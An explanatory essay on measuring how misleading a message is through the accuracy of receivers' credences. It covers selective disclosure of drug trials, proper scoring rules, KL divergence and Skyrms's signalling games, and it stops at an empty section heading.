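# Measuring how misleading a message is by the accuracy of the beliefs it leaves behind

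## What does it mean to measure how misleading a message is?

A message misleads when it leaves its receivers with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have. False statements often do this, and true ones can too, usually because the speaker reports only part of the evidence. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied such messages, and AI researchers have recently begun to as well. One family of measures is based only on the receiver's beliefs. These measures calculate the distance between the probabilities the receiver holds after the message and a standard, such as the probabilities that all the evidence supports.

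Suppose that a firm has run ten trials of a new drug, of which three came out positive and seven negative. The firm truthfully announces that three trials found a benefit, but does not mention the other seven. A trial comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not. The receiver of the message is a doctor whose initial credence that the drug works, meaning the probability she gives it, is 0.5.

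The doctor takes the three trials at face value, as though the firm had run no others. She can update her credence, or revise it in light of the evidence, by applying Bayes's theorem to the odds that the drug works. These odds start at 1 to 1. A positive trial has a probability of 0.6 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not, so each one doubles the odds. Three positive trials bring them to 8 to 1, which is a credence of 8/9, or about 0.889.

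Now suppose she also learns the results of the other seven trials, all negative. A negative trial has probability 0.4 if the drug works and 0.7 if it does not, so each one multiplies the odds by 4/7. Together the seven multiply the odds by about 0.0199, which lowers them from 8 to about 0.159 to 1, a credence of 0.137. This is her full-information posterior, the credence she would reach after learning all the relevant evidence and not only what the firm chose to report. She would then think that the drug probably does nothing, whereas the firm's wholly accurate announcement leaves her thinking it very likely works.

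An investigator scores the receiver against the full-information posterior, *p*. The remaining gap is the distance from *p* to the doctor's credence after the announcement, *q*. There are several competing ways to measure that distance, but for a single proposition, subtraction is enough as a first look, and it gives 0.889 − 0.137 = 0.752.

A remaining gap does not by itself show that the firm misled the doctor, because her credence of 0.5 was already 0.363 from the benchmark before the firm spoke. Her credence without the message is the baseline, *r*. The added gap is the remaining gap minus the gap at the baseline, which here is 0.752 − 0.363 = 0.389. A message is misleading if its added gap is positive. If the firm had mentioned only one negative trial, the doctor's credence would have dropped to 0.364. That is still 0.226 too high, but it is closer to the benchmark than the baseline is,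 so the added gap would have been negative.

The same words can score quite differently when another firm says them. Suppose a competitor has run only three trials, and all three succeeded. Its announcement that three trials found a benefit moves the doctor's belief to 0.889, which is also what the full evidence supports, so there is no gap. The score depends on the message, the evidence behind it, and the person who receives it.

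### Falsehood, intent and harm

The calculation uses only credences, so it leaves out other things people care about, including whether the statement was false, what the speaker intended, and how much harm it did. If the first firm had falsely claimed that it ran only three trials and that each found a benefit, the doctor would have reached the same credence of 0.889, with the same added gap. The result is also the same whether the marketing department hid seven reports or a junior press officer had only ever seen three files. And the same rise in credence, from 0.137 to 0.889, can do different amounts of harm. A doctor who prescribes a new drug only above a credence of 0.95 will not prescribe this one at either credence, so her patients fare the same. A doctor with a threshold of 0.6 will start prescribing a drug that probably does not work.

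Lying, deceiving and misleading differ on these points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The lie need not succeed, and the statement need not even be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade and happens to name the real one, but he has still lied. Deceiving does require a result, traditionally a false belief in the victim, and many philosophers add that the deceiver must cause it on purpose. They use "mislead" more broadly, for causing false beliefs with or without intent. A speaker can also deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call a palter. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she replies that he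 has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true but hides the fact that she went out with him last night. A firm that deliberately withholds seven trials is doing much the same thing.

These definitions treat belief as something a person either has or lacks, but the doctor with a credence of 0.889 may not flatly believe anything about the drug. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, hold that a signal can mislead without producing a false belief, so long as it moves the receiver's credences further from the truth. A large bet in poker, for example, may raise enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing him that the bettor's hand is strong. They call a misleading signal "deceptive" only if it benefits the sender. Biologists can look for this benefit even in fireflies, which presumably have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. *What is Disinformation?*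 similarly defines disinformation as misleading information whose function is to mislead, so disinformation can be true.

Of the available schemes, the one from economics best fits a numerical measure. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) separates lying, deception and damage. Lying depends on the message's accepted meaning and on what the speaker believes. Deception depends on the beliefs the message produces, compared with those that another available message would have produced. Damage depends on how well the receiver's decision turns out. Any of these can occur without the others. Sellers who inflate their claims to buyers who fully expect it are lying but deceive nobody. A physician who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient for the patient's own good. An added gap comes close to measuring deception in Sobel's sense, but "misleading" is still the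 safer word because most people take "deception" to imply intent.

Some people seem to mind misleading others even when they cannot lie. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 414 students in which a sender saw the colour of an urn, red or yellow, and a number of lettered balls drawn from it. The sender could show some of these balls to a receiver but could not invent any, so every message was true. Senders earned more the more confident the receiver became that the urn was red. Most showed the balls that best supported red, whatever the urn's colour. A minority did so only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held those balls back and often showed the ones that least supported red. In the version where senders could show three balls out of ten, this group made up 9% of senders and gave up nearly half its potential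 earnings, making about 32 points a round against about 60 for senders who always showed the balls that best supported red. Farina and colleagues interpret this behaviour as an aversion to deceiving.

### The receiver's interpretation

The figure of 0.889 depends on the assumption that the doctor doesn't consider that the firm might have selected its trials. Changing that assumption changes every number that follows. The table keeps the announcement and the ten trials fixed and varies only what she takes for granted.

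| What the doctor assumes | Her credence afterwards | Remaining gap | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm ran three trials | 0.889 | 0.752 | 0.389 |
| The firm ran ten, and reports three successes whenever it has at least three | 0.615 | 0.478 | 0.115 |
| The firm ran ten, and reports every success it has | 0.137 | 0 | −0.363 |

In the middle row, the doctor has learned only that at least three of the ten trials succeeded. The probability of this is 0.988 if the drug works and 0.617 if it does not, so the odds that it works rise to just 1.6 to 1. In the last row, she can work out that the other seven trials failed, so the firm gains nothing by omitting them. Economists call the general form of this reasoning unraveling. Once receivers treat every omission as bad news, senders have no reason to omit anything.

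Real receivers fall short of this. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, the red and yellow urns were equally likely, and a ball marked A came up in 45% of draws from the red urn and 10% of draws from the yellow one. A single A drawn at random therefore supports a credence in red of about 0.82, which was also the receivers' average guess when the sender had only one ball to show. When the sender had picked the ball out of fifty, and the receivers knew it, their average guess fell to 0.64. They corrected for the selection, but too little. With fifty draws a sender almost always has an A whatever the colour of the urn, so if every sender simply showed the best ball, an A would be almost no evidence of red and the guess should stay close to 0.5. Actual senders were more scrupulous than that, which made an A somewhat stronger evidence. Even so, for messages of the same quality, receivers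 lowered their guesses by about 17 points out of 100, when the best response to the senders' actual behaviour was to lower them by about 26.

An average of this sort may describe hardly anyone. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports a different experiment, in which participants estimated the mean of six numbers after a computer had shown them mostly the numbers that agreed with their own first guess. Participants knew the selection rule. In one round the visible numbers were 130, 130, 150 and 70, and the two hidden ones were both 50. The visible numbers average 120. A participant who reasons that the hidden numbers must be below 100, and fills in their expected value, arrives at 103.3. The true mean was 96.7. For 60% of participants, the typical answer matched either full correction or no correction, and the rest were in between or hard to classify. If doctors resemble these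 participants, the firm's announcement misleads some of them badly and others much less, and a single number for "the receiver" hides that difference. Enke also found that an on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut participants' neglect of them by roughly half, so the surroundings of a message can change how much it misleads even when its content stays the same.

Participants in both experiments were told how much evidence lay behind what they saw, but a doctor reading an announcement usually doesn't know. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, observes that it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete, and models a receiver who is unsure how much data the sender began with. Senders with plenty of data and a weak case drop observations until what remains looks like the full dataset of a sender with a strong case. Receivers respond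 with partial scepticism, which leaves honest senders with little data worse off. The same problem arises in the drug case. Suppose the doctor thinks the firm is equally likely to have run three trials or ten, and expects a firm with ten to report three successes whenever it can. The announcement then raises her belief from 0.5 to about 0.651. If the speaker is the competitor that ran three trials and succeeded in all of them, her belief is 0.238 too low, even though she has heard the whole truth. Her belief is still closer to the benchmark than it was before, so the competitor has not misled her, but it could not close the remaining gap with this announcement alone, however candid it was.

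Regulators' judgments also depend on how a message is interpreted. The US Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably, and Sobel points out that a reasonable consumer might be credulous, fully rational or some mixture of the two. Measures built on the accuracy of beliefs do not settle which kind of consumer to assume, because they take the receiver's response as given. Someone must first supply *q* by asking real receivers, modelling them or stipulating how they reason, and a mistake in *q* leads to a mistake in the gap.

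### The choices behind the number

Even with the doctor's response fixed, an investigator has to choose a benchmark, a baseline, a distance measure, and a set of propositions with weights. The benchmark could be the truth instead of the full-information posterior. Given the ten trials, the drug still has a 0.137 probability of working. If it does work, the firm's selective announcement counts as an improvement, because 0.889 is closer to the truth than 0.5 was.

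The choice of baseline matters as much. The announcement widens the gap by 0.389 compared with silence, which leaves the doctor's belief at 0.5, and by 0.752 compared with full disclosure, which would have left no gap. The lone negative trial from earlier would have helped her compared with silence but misled her compared with full disclosure.

If the rule is subtraction, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 counts the same as a fall from 0.11 to 0.01, although the second comes close to ruling the drug out and the first barely changes anything. Other rules treat the two falls differently. Fallis and Lewis note that formal epistemologists, the philosophers who study credences mathematically, have not agreed on how to measure inaccuracy, or on whether there is only one correct measure.

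The result also depends on which propositions are scored. So far the only one has been that the drug works, but the announcement affects the doctor's other beliefs too. She learns from it that at least three trials succeeded, which is true, and is encouraged to think that most of them did, which is false. The firm might also publish the dates, sites and sample sizes of its three successful trials, all accurately. If an investigator gives each of these facts the same weight as the other propositions, the doctor's gains in accuracy on them can outweigh her error about the drug and make the average added gap negative. Giving more weight to whether the drug works would prevent that, but someone then has to decide how much more, and whose priorities the weights should reflect.

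## How do scoring rules and divergences turn the gap into a number?

Most measures in this family replace subtraction with a scoring rule, a formula that penalizes credences once the truth is known. Meteorologists were the first to use scoring rules, to grade weather forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier proposed his rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. An investigator can grade a receiver's credences in the same way, and a good scoring rule also gives a distance between those credences and the benchmark.

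### Three scoring rules

The log, Brier and spherical scores all apply to a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. In the drug case there are two: the drug works, or it does not. Write qᵢ for the receiver's credence in possibility i. If i turns out to be the true one, her penalty is

- −ln qᵢ under the log score
- Σⱼ (vⱼ − qⱼ)² under the Brier score, where vⱼ is 1 for the true possibility and 0 for the others
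- 1 − qᵢ / √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) under the spherical score

Some papers, including Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), reverse the signs and treat scores as rewards, but the results are the same.

The log, Brier and spherical penalties are all 0 for a receiver who is certain of the truth. The log penalty depends only on her credence in the true possibility. It is 0.693 at a credence of 0.5, 2.303 at 0.1 and infinite at 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 2, and the spherical penalty never exceeds 1. Both also depend on how she divides the rest of her credence among the false possibilities, if there is more than one.

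These are the doctor's penalties before and after the firm's announcement:

| Her credence that the drug works | Truth | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (before) | Either | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| 0.889 (after) | It works | 0.118 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 0.889 (after) | It does not | 2.197 | 1.580 | 0.876 |

The announcement lowers her penalty if the drug works and raises it if it does not. Nobody knows whether it works, but the ten trials together support a credence of 0.137 that it does. The investigator can therefore calculate an expected penalty by weighting the two penalties by 0.137 and 0.863. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.693 before the announcement and 1.912 after it.

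All three rules are strictly proper, which means that a person minimises her expected penalty, calculated using her own credences, only by reporting those credences. When the investigator calculates the expected penalty using the benchmark *p* instead, it is lowest for a receiver whose credences are exactly *p*. Any other receiver has a higher expected penalty, and the excess is the remaining gap.

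### From penalties to distances

The excess has a simple formula in each case. Under the log score, the investigator thinks that the penalty −ln qᵢ will occur with probability pᵢ, so the expected penalty is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ gives

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of *p*, which does not depend on *q*. Even a receiver who had read all ten trials would face this expected penalty, because the trials leave some doubt about whether the drug works. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p||q), which is the extra log penalty the investigator expects from using *q* in place of *p*.

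For the Brier score, expanding the square turns the penalty when i is true into 1 − 2qᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼ². Its average under *p* is 1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ². Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ² gives

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Again the first term depends only on *p*. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of credences. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, gives both results. For the spherical score, the same steps give a gap of √(Σ pᵢ²) − Σ pᵢqᵢ / √(Σ qᵢ²). If *p* and *q* are treated as vectors, this is the length of *p* times one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

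According to Waghmare and Ziegel, every proper scoring rule has its own entropy and divergence, and the expected penalty is their sum. The divergence is never negative, and for a strictly proper rule it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The figures for the drug are as follows.

| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty at the benchmark, 0.137 | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0.126 |
| Expected penalty at the baseline, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
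| Expected penalty after the message, 0.889 | 1.912 | 1.367 | 0.757 |
| Gap at the baseline | 0.293 | 0.263 | 0.166 |
| Remaining gap after the message | 1.512 | 1.130 | 0.630 |
| Added gap | 1.219 | 0.867 | 0.464 |

The firm misled the doctor by all three rules, though other messages can be misleading by one strictly proper rule and not by another. The columns are in different units, so comparing them does not show that the announcement was more misleading by the log score than by the Brier score. The scale of the Brier score also depends on how it is defined. Waghmare and Ziegel define it for a yes-or-no question as the squared error on the "yes" alone, which would halve every figure in that column. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant never changes the sign of the added gap.

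The entropy term is the same before and after the message, so it cancels, and the added gap is the difference between two expected penalties. An investigator can therefore estimate the average added gap across many drugs without calculating the benchmark *p* for any of them. She waits until the truth about the drugs comes out, scores the doctors who saw an announcement and those who did not, and takes the difference between the two average penalties. This estimate relies on the drugs turning out to work as often as the full evidence suggested.

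### What the numbers mean

The log figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Raising *e* to the power of a gap in nats converts it to a ratio of credences. For the doctor, *e* to the power 1.512 is about 4.5, so across many drugs with the same trial record, her credence in whatever turns out to be true would be smaller than the benchmark's by a factor of 4.5, taking a geometric average. Before the announcement the factor was only 1.34. The factor of 4.5 averages over two cases. She gave the truth about 6.5 times as much credence as the benchmark did if the drug works, but about 7.8 times less if it does not, which is much more likely.

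The Brier gap is easier to understand through decisions. The earlier doctors prescribed the drug only if their credence passed some threshold, such as 0.6 or 0.95. Suppose that prescribing a useless drug causes a loss of *t* and withholding a working one causes a loss of 1 − *t*. It then makes sense to prescribe when the drug's probability of working is above *t*. If the true probability is 0.137 and *t* is higher than that, the average loss from prescribing is *t* − 0.137 greater than from withholding. A doctor with a credence of 0.889 makes this mistake at every threshold between 0.137 and 0.889. Her average extra loss is 0.463 at a threshold of 0.6 and zero at 0.95, because there she does not prescribe.

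Adding up these losses over all thresholds, with equal weight on each, gives 0.282, a quarter of the Brier gap of 1.130. Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, a proper rule for a yes-or-no question corresponds to a weighting of the thresholds, a general result that Gneiting and Raftery also describe. The log score gives much more weight than the Brier score to thresholds near 0 and 1, where a decision-maker needs near-certainty before acting or refraining. An investigator who knows what kinds of decision the receivers face therefore has some reason to prefer one rule to another.

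### Why the rule has to be proper

A natural alternative is to score the receiver by the absolute distance between her credence and the truth, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in some proposition and the receiver's credence is *c*. Her penalty is 1 − *c* if the proposition is true and *c* if it is false, so the expected penalty is

0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.6 − 0.2c

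The expected penalty falls steadily as *c* rises. It is 0.48 at 0.6, the credence that the evidence supports, and 0.40 at 1. A speaker who exaggerated until the receiver felt certain would therefore seem to have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs than one who conveyed exactly what the evidence showed. In the drug case, the best credence under this rule is 0, with an expected penalty of 0.137, while the full-information posterior gets 0.237. A press release that falsely declared the drug worthless beyond all doubt would therefore get a lower expected penalty than full publication of the ten trials.

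The absolute-distance rule gives stranger results when there are more propositions. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, considers someone who believes that a die is fair, so for each face she has a credence of 5/6 that it will not come up. Under this rule, she should expect to do better by being certain of each face that it won't come up, although one of them must. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, exactly one of three possibilities is true. A credence of 1/3 in each gets a total penalty of 4/3, while a credence of 0 in all three gets 1, so the zero credences do better whichever possibility is true, and not only on average. Joyce names Paul Horwich and Patrick Maher as defenders of the absolute score.

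The subtraction in the original drug example avoids this fault because it measures the distance from the doctor's belief to the benchmark, not to the truth, and that distance is zero when *q* equals *p*. But no proper scoring rule produces it. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by Savage, which implies that for two possibilities, a distance that is the same in both directions can come from a proper rule only if it is a multiple of the squared difference. Anyone who prefers plain subtraction, as in one measure that researchers have applied to language models, therefore has to know the benchmark and cannot recover the same quantity by scoring receivers against outcomes.

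Absolute distance belongs to a family of rules that raise the distance from the truth to some power. Joyce shows that only the square, which is the Brier score, is strictly proper. With a power between 1 and 2, a person who leans towards one answer can lower her expected penalty by moving her credence further from 0.5, and with a power above 2 she can lower it by moving closer to 0.5. For example, if her actual credence is 0.7, the credence that minimizes her expected penalty is about 0.845 with a power of 3/2 and about 0.604 with a power of 3.

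Joyce argues for excluding such rules because they would make reasonable credences undermine themselves. A person with a credence of 0.7 would have to estimate that some other credence was better, yet go on relying on 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument. Any set of probabilities might be the objective chances, and a person who learned only that they were the chances would have to adopt them. A measure of accuracy should not then give her a reason to change them. Alan Hájek has objected that credences about the chances themselves may not be possible chances, and the same worry could apply to credences about ethics or mathematics.

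Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that if only accuracy has value, scoring rules need not be strictly proper. They compare scoring rules to exam marking. A teacher who gives no marks for a wrong answer encourages guessing, and one who deducts marks discourages it, but both care about accuracy. Similarly, the 3/2 and 3 powers both give their best score to someone who is certain of the truth, and both improve a person's score whenever she moves closer to it. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that the 3/2 power might suit stockbrokers and the 3 power doctors, and argue that accuracy alone does not rule out either.

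They may be right about accuracy in general, but that matters less for measuring how misleading a message is. An investigator who uses the full-information posterior as her benchmark has already decided which credences should count as having no gap. If she then used a power of 3/2, she would contradict that benchmark, because a receiver who had seen all the evidence and weighed it correctly would get a worse expected score than one who had been pushed to a more extreme view. Only a strictly proper rule avoids this for every possible *p*.

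### Goldman's measure

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used an improper measure in his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*. He values a person's belief on a question by the credence she gives to the true answer, so the doctor with credence 0.889 that the drug works would score 0.889 if it does and 0.111 if it does not. For a yes-or-no question, this score is one minus the absolute distance from the truth, so it has the same bias towards overconfidence.

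Using this measure, Goldman claimed that someone who starts with accurate estimates of how reliable the evidence is, and updates on it by Bayes's theorem, is objectively likely to end up closer to the truth. "Objectively" means that the average uses the actual probabilities of the evidence, given the true answer, and not the person's own guess about what she will see. Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, argues that accurate estimates of reliability are harder to get than they sound, and that there is less value than it seems in being likely to end up closer to the truth in Goldman's sense.

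Whether fair evidence can be expected to improve a belief depends on the measure. Suppose the drug works, and the doctor, still at 8/9, is about to see one more trial, fairly reported. It comes out positive with probability 0.6, which would raise her to 16/17, and negative with probability 0.4, which would lower her to 32/39. The reciprocal of her credence in the truth is 9/8, or 1.125, before the trial, and its average after the trial is 0.6 × 17/16 + 0.4 × 39/32, which is also 1.125. Bayes's theorem guarantees that the two are equal. So if a measure values a credence by a convex function of its reciprocal, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, the average value cannot fall. Goldman and Shaked proved in 1991 that experiments are always objectively expected to help on all such measures, which they called reciprocally convex. Goldman's own measure is one of them, as is the log score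 when written as a reward.

Fallis and Liddell (2002), in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, argue that every scientifically acceptable measure is a proper scoring rule, and prove that no bounded proper rule is reciprocally convex. The Brier score is bounded, so the guarantee fails for it. In the example, the doctor updates correctly on an honest report but becomes less accurate on average by the Brier score, with her penalty rising from 0.0247 before the extra trial to an average of 0.0299 after it. The log penalty, which has no upper bound, falls slightly, from 0.118 to 0.116.

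She would not expect this, because she does not know that the drug works. Calculated from her own credences, her expected Brier penalty falls from 0.198 to 0.190, and under a proper rule new evidence never raises the expected penalty calculated this way. But an investigator who used the Brier score to compare her beliefs with the truth would find the report of this trial misleading on average, even though nobody had selected or distorted anything.

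### How far beliefs move, and in which direction

KL divergence also appears in measures of how informative a message is, which are easy to confuse with measures of misleadingness. To quantify how much meaning a message has for a decision maker, Weinberger (2025), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, defines its pragmatic information as the KL divergence of the receiver's new probabilities from her old ones, or KL(q||r) in the notation used here. In data compression terms, this is the expected saving in code length from using a code designed for the new probabilities instead of one designed for the old.

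For the doctor, the firm's announcement carries 0.344 nats, or about 0.50 bits, of pragmatic information. The same announcement from the competitor whose three trials all succeeded carries the same amount, but leaves her exactly at the benchmark. The results of all ten of the first firm's trials would carry only about 0.42 bits, so by this measure the misleading announcement is more informative than the full results.

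Pragmatic information and the added gap are both computed by averaging the same quantity, but with different weights. For each possibility, that quantity is the logarithm of the receiver's new credence divided by her old one, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ). After the firm's announcement, it is 0.575 for "the drug works" and −1.504 for "it does not". Weighting these values by the doctor's new credences gives the pragmatic information, 0.344. Weighting them by the benchmark gives −1.219, which is the added gap with its sign reversed. Pragmatic information is never negative, but the added gap can be positive or negative, depending on whether her credence moved towards the possibilities that the evidence supports.

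Weinberger acknowledges that disinformation can be very effective at changing what people do, and says his definition assumes, "perhaps naively!", that the new probabilities are an improvement. When the new probabilities are the full-information posterior, the assumption holds and the pragmatic information equals the gap the message has closed. Otherwise, it measures only how far the receiver's probabilities have moved.

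He also notes that earlier authors left open which of the two distributions should come first. The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The first distribution supplies the weights, and the divergence is the expected extra penalty for holding the second. KL(p||q) weights the doctor's log penalties by the benchmark, so this is the version that comes from scoring the receiver. KL(q||p) is the extra penalty that the doctor, relying on her own credence of 0.889, would expect somebody with the benchmark credence of 0.137 to suffer. The Brier divergence is the same in both directions, so the order doesn't matter.

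After the firm's announcement the two versions are close, at 1.51 and 1.43 nats, but in other cases one can rise while the other falls. Suppose that instead of the firm's announcement, the doctor had read a hostile newspaper article that lowered her credence from 0.5 to 0.005. KL(p||q) rises from 0.293 to 0.332, so the article misled her, because she has nearly ruled out a possibility that still has about one chance in seven. The reversed divergence falls from 0.373 to 0.125, so by that measure the article helped. This is because the reversed divergence weights each possibility by the doctor's own credence, and she now gives almost none to the possibility that the drug works.

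The two directions of KL divergence differ most when p or q assigns probability 1 to an outcome. If a message made the doctor certain that the drug works, KL(p||q) would be infinite, while KL(q||p) would be about 1.99 nats. If the benchmark is the truth, with probability 1 on whatever is the case, KL(p||q) reduces to the ordinary log score, but KL(q||p) is infinite for every receiver who has any doubt.

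## Is a message misleading whenever it makes something false more probable?

The drug example had only two possibilities, so any message that made the truth less probable made the falsehood more probable. With three or more possibilities, a message can make both the truth and a falsehood more probable. Philosophers who study signalling have disagreed about whether such a message misleads, and the dispute led some to define misleading signals by the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs.

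They work with the sender-receiver game, a model that David Lewis introduced in 1969. The world is in one of several states. A sender sees which one and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine what each player gains. Lewis assumed rational players, but Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection can produce the same kind of signalling in much simpler organisms, as Godfrey-Smith (2012) explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. A signal has no meaning in advance. It carries information only because senders use it more in some states than in others, so receiving it changes the probabilities of the states. For a firefly or a bacterium, which presumably has no credences, these probabilities are the frequencies of the states among the occasions when the signal occurs.

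### Skyrms's test

In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms proposed that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The first condition is redundant because, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) note in *Deception*, the probabilities must add up to 1, so if the true state becomes less probable, some false state becomes more probable. The test is therefore whether the signal raises the probability of any false state. Skyrms calls a signal that carries misinformation deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver. He measures the benefit and the harm against what each would have gained if the receiver had known the true state.

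Fallis and Lewis examine the test using one of Skyrms's own games and add a story about an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. A male who meets a female cannot see which type she is, but has to choose where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
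| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

With no signal, the male does best to choose the water, where his average payoff is 6.7. Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females send signal A and aquatic females send signal B. A male who receives B goes to the water. A male who receives A can rule out the aquatic type, so his probabilities for the three types change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). He would now get 8 for certain at the beach, but only 5 on average on dry land or in the water, so he chooses the beach.

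When an amphibious female sends A, the probability of the false claim that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She gains 10 instead of the 2 she would have gained if the male had known her type, and he gains 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him. The same is true of a terrestrial female who sends A, because she raises the probability that she is amphibious.

### Learning where the ball is not

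Fallis and Lewis object that the male has only learned something true. They compare him to a passer-by in a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and the passer-by turns over the third cup and finds it empty. Her probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did. If the ball is under the first cup, the second has become more probable, so by Skyrms's test she has been misled. But she now knows one place where the ball is not, and the first cup has gained as much probability as the second.

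The shell game is an ordinary elimination, and under Skyrms's test any elimination is misleading if it leaves at least one false possibility open. By this standard, a detective who cleared ten suspects one at a time, until only the culprit remained, would be misled at every step except the last.

Evidence that eliminates nothing can give even stranger results. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and evidence moves the passer-by from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). By Skyrms's test the evidence is misleading, because the second cup has become more probable. Evidence that moved her straight back would also be misleading, because the third cup would rise from 1/5 to 1/3. If the next piece of evidence instead moved her to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), that would be misleading too, because the third cup would rise from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet the two misleading steps together would clearly improve her beliefs,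 since the true cup would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 and both false cups would fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

Two pieces of evidence can be misleading separately and helpful together. Fallis and Lewis observe that this usually happens because the second piece would not mislead someone who already had the first. Here the passer-by already has the first piece, but the second still counts as misleading under Skyrms's test. That is wrong, because each piece is evidence against an empty cup, like turning the cup over but weaker. The first piece halves the odds of the third cup relative to each of the others, and the second does the same to the second cup. When an empty cup loses probability, the other empty cup gains some of it.

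### Accuracy as the test

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that a misleading signal moves the probabilities away from the truth, but measure the movement differently. On their definition, a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities less accurate. In the terms used for the drug example, this is a positive added gap, with the truth as the benchmark and the receiver's beliefs before the signal as the baseline. These are the penalties in the shell game when the ball is under the first cup:

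| Probabilities | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.423 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.916 | 0.560 | 0.333 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.184 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.293 |

Finding the third cup empty lowers the penalty under every rule, and so do both of the steps that looked misleading before. Only the step back from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) raises it. A shift and its reversal can no longer both be misleading, because if one raises the penalty, the other lowers it. But the rules don't always give the same verdict on eliminations, because an elimination can raise the Brier penalty when the starting probabilities are unequal.

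Skyrms already uses KL divergence to measure how far a signal moves the probabilities, and the divergence from the truth to the receiver's probabilities is the log score. Fallis and Lewis remark that it would make sense for him to use this score as his test of misleadingness. A signal would then mislead if and only if it made the true state less probable. This condition is the first half of his own test, and it was redundant only because the test also included the second half.

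Godfrey-Smith had made the same calculation in his review. If a signal leaves the probabilities of three states at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second state is true, the signal's content is one bit away from the truth. Skyrms identified a signal's content with the changes it makes to the probabilities, but Godfrey-Smith suggests that the probabilities after the signal are a better candidate. A receiver who knows those probabilities gains nothing from also learning how much they have changed.

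Because no rule is generally accepted, Fallis and Lewis look for cases where all the proposed rules agree. One such case is a version of the mating game in which the females use their signals less consistently. Terrestrial females now send A seven times in nine and B otherwise, amphibious females send B seven times in nine and A otherwise, and aquatic females always send a third signal, C. A male who receives A assigns probabilities of (7/9, 2/9, 0) to the female being terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. He still prefers the beach, with a payoff of 8, to dry land, with an average payoff of 7.8.

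When an amphibious female sends A, the male's probability for the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9, but he also correctly rules out the aquatic type. Fallis and Lewis show that he is still worse informed overall by introducing a third set of probabilities, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This set is more accurate than his new probabilities, (7/9, 2/9, 0), because it assigns more to the truth and no more to either falsehood. His original probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), are at least as accurate as the third set, because they assign the same to the truth and spread the rest evenly over the falsehoods. Some scoring rules reward an even spread and others ignore it, but none of the proposed rules penalizes it. The signal therefore makes the male's beliefs less accurate. His log penalty rises from 1.099 to 1.504, his Brier penalty from 0.667 to 1.210 and his spherical penalty from 0.423 to 0.725.

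### Benefit, maintenance and misuse

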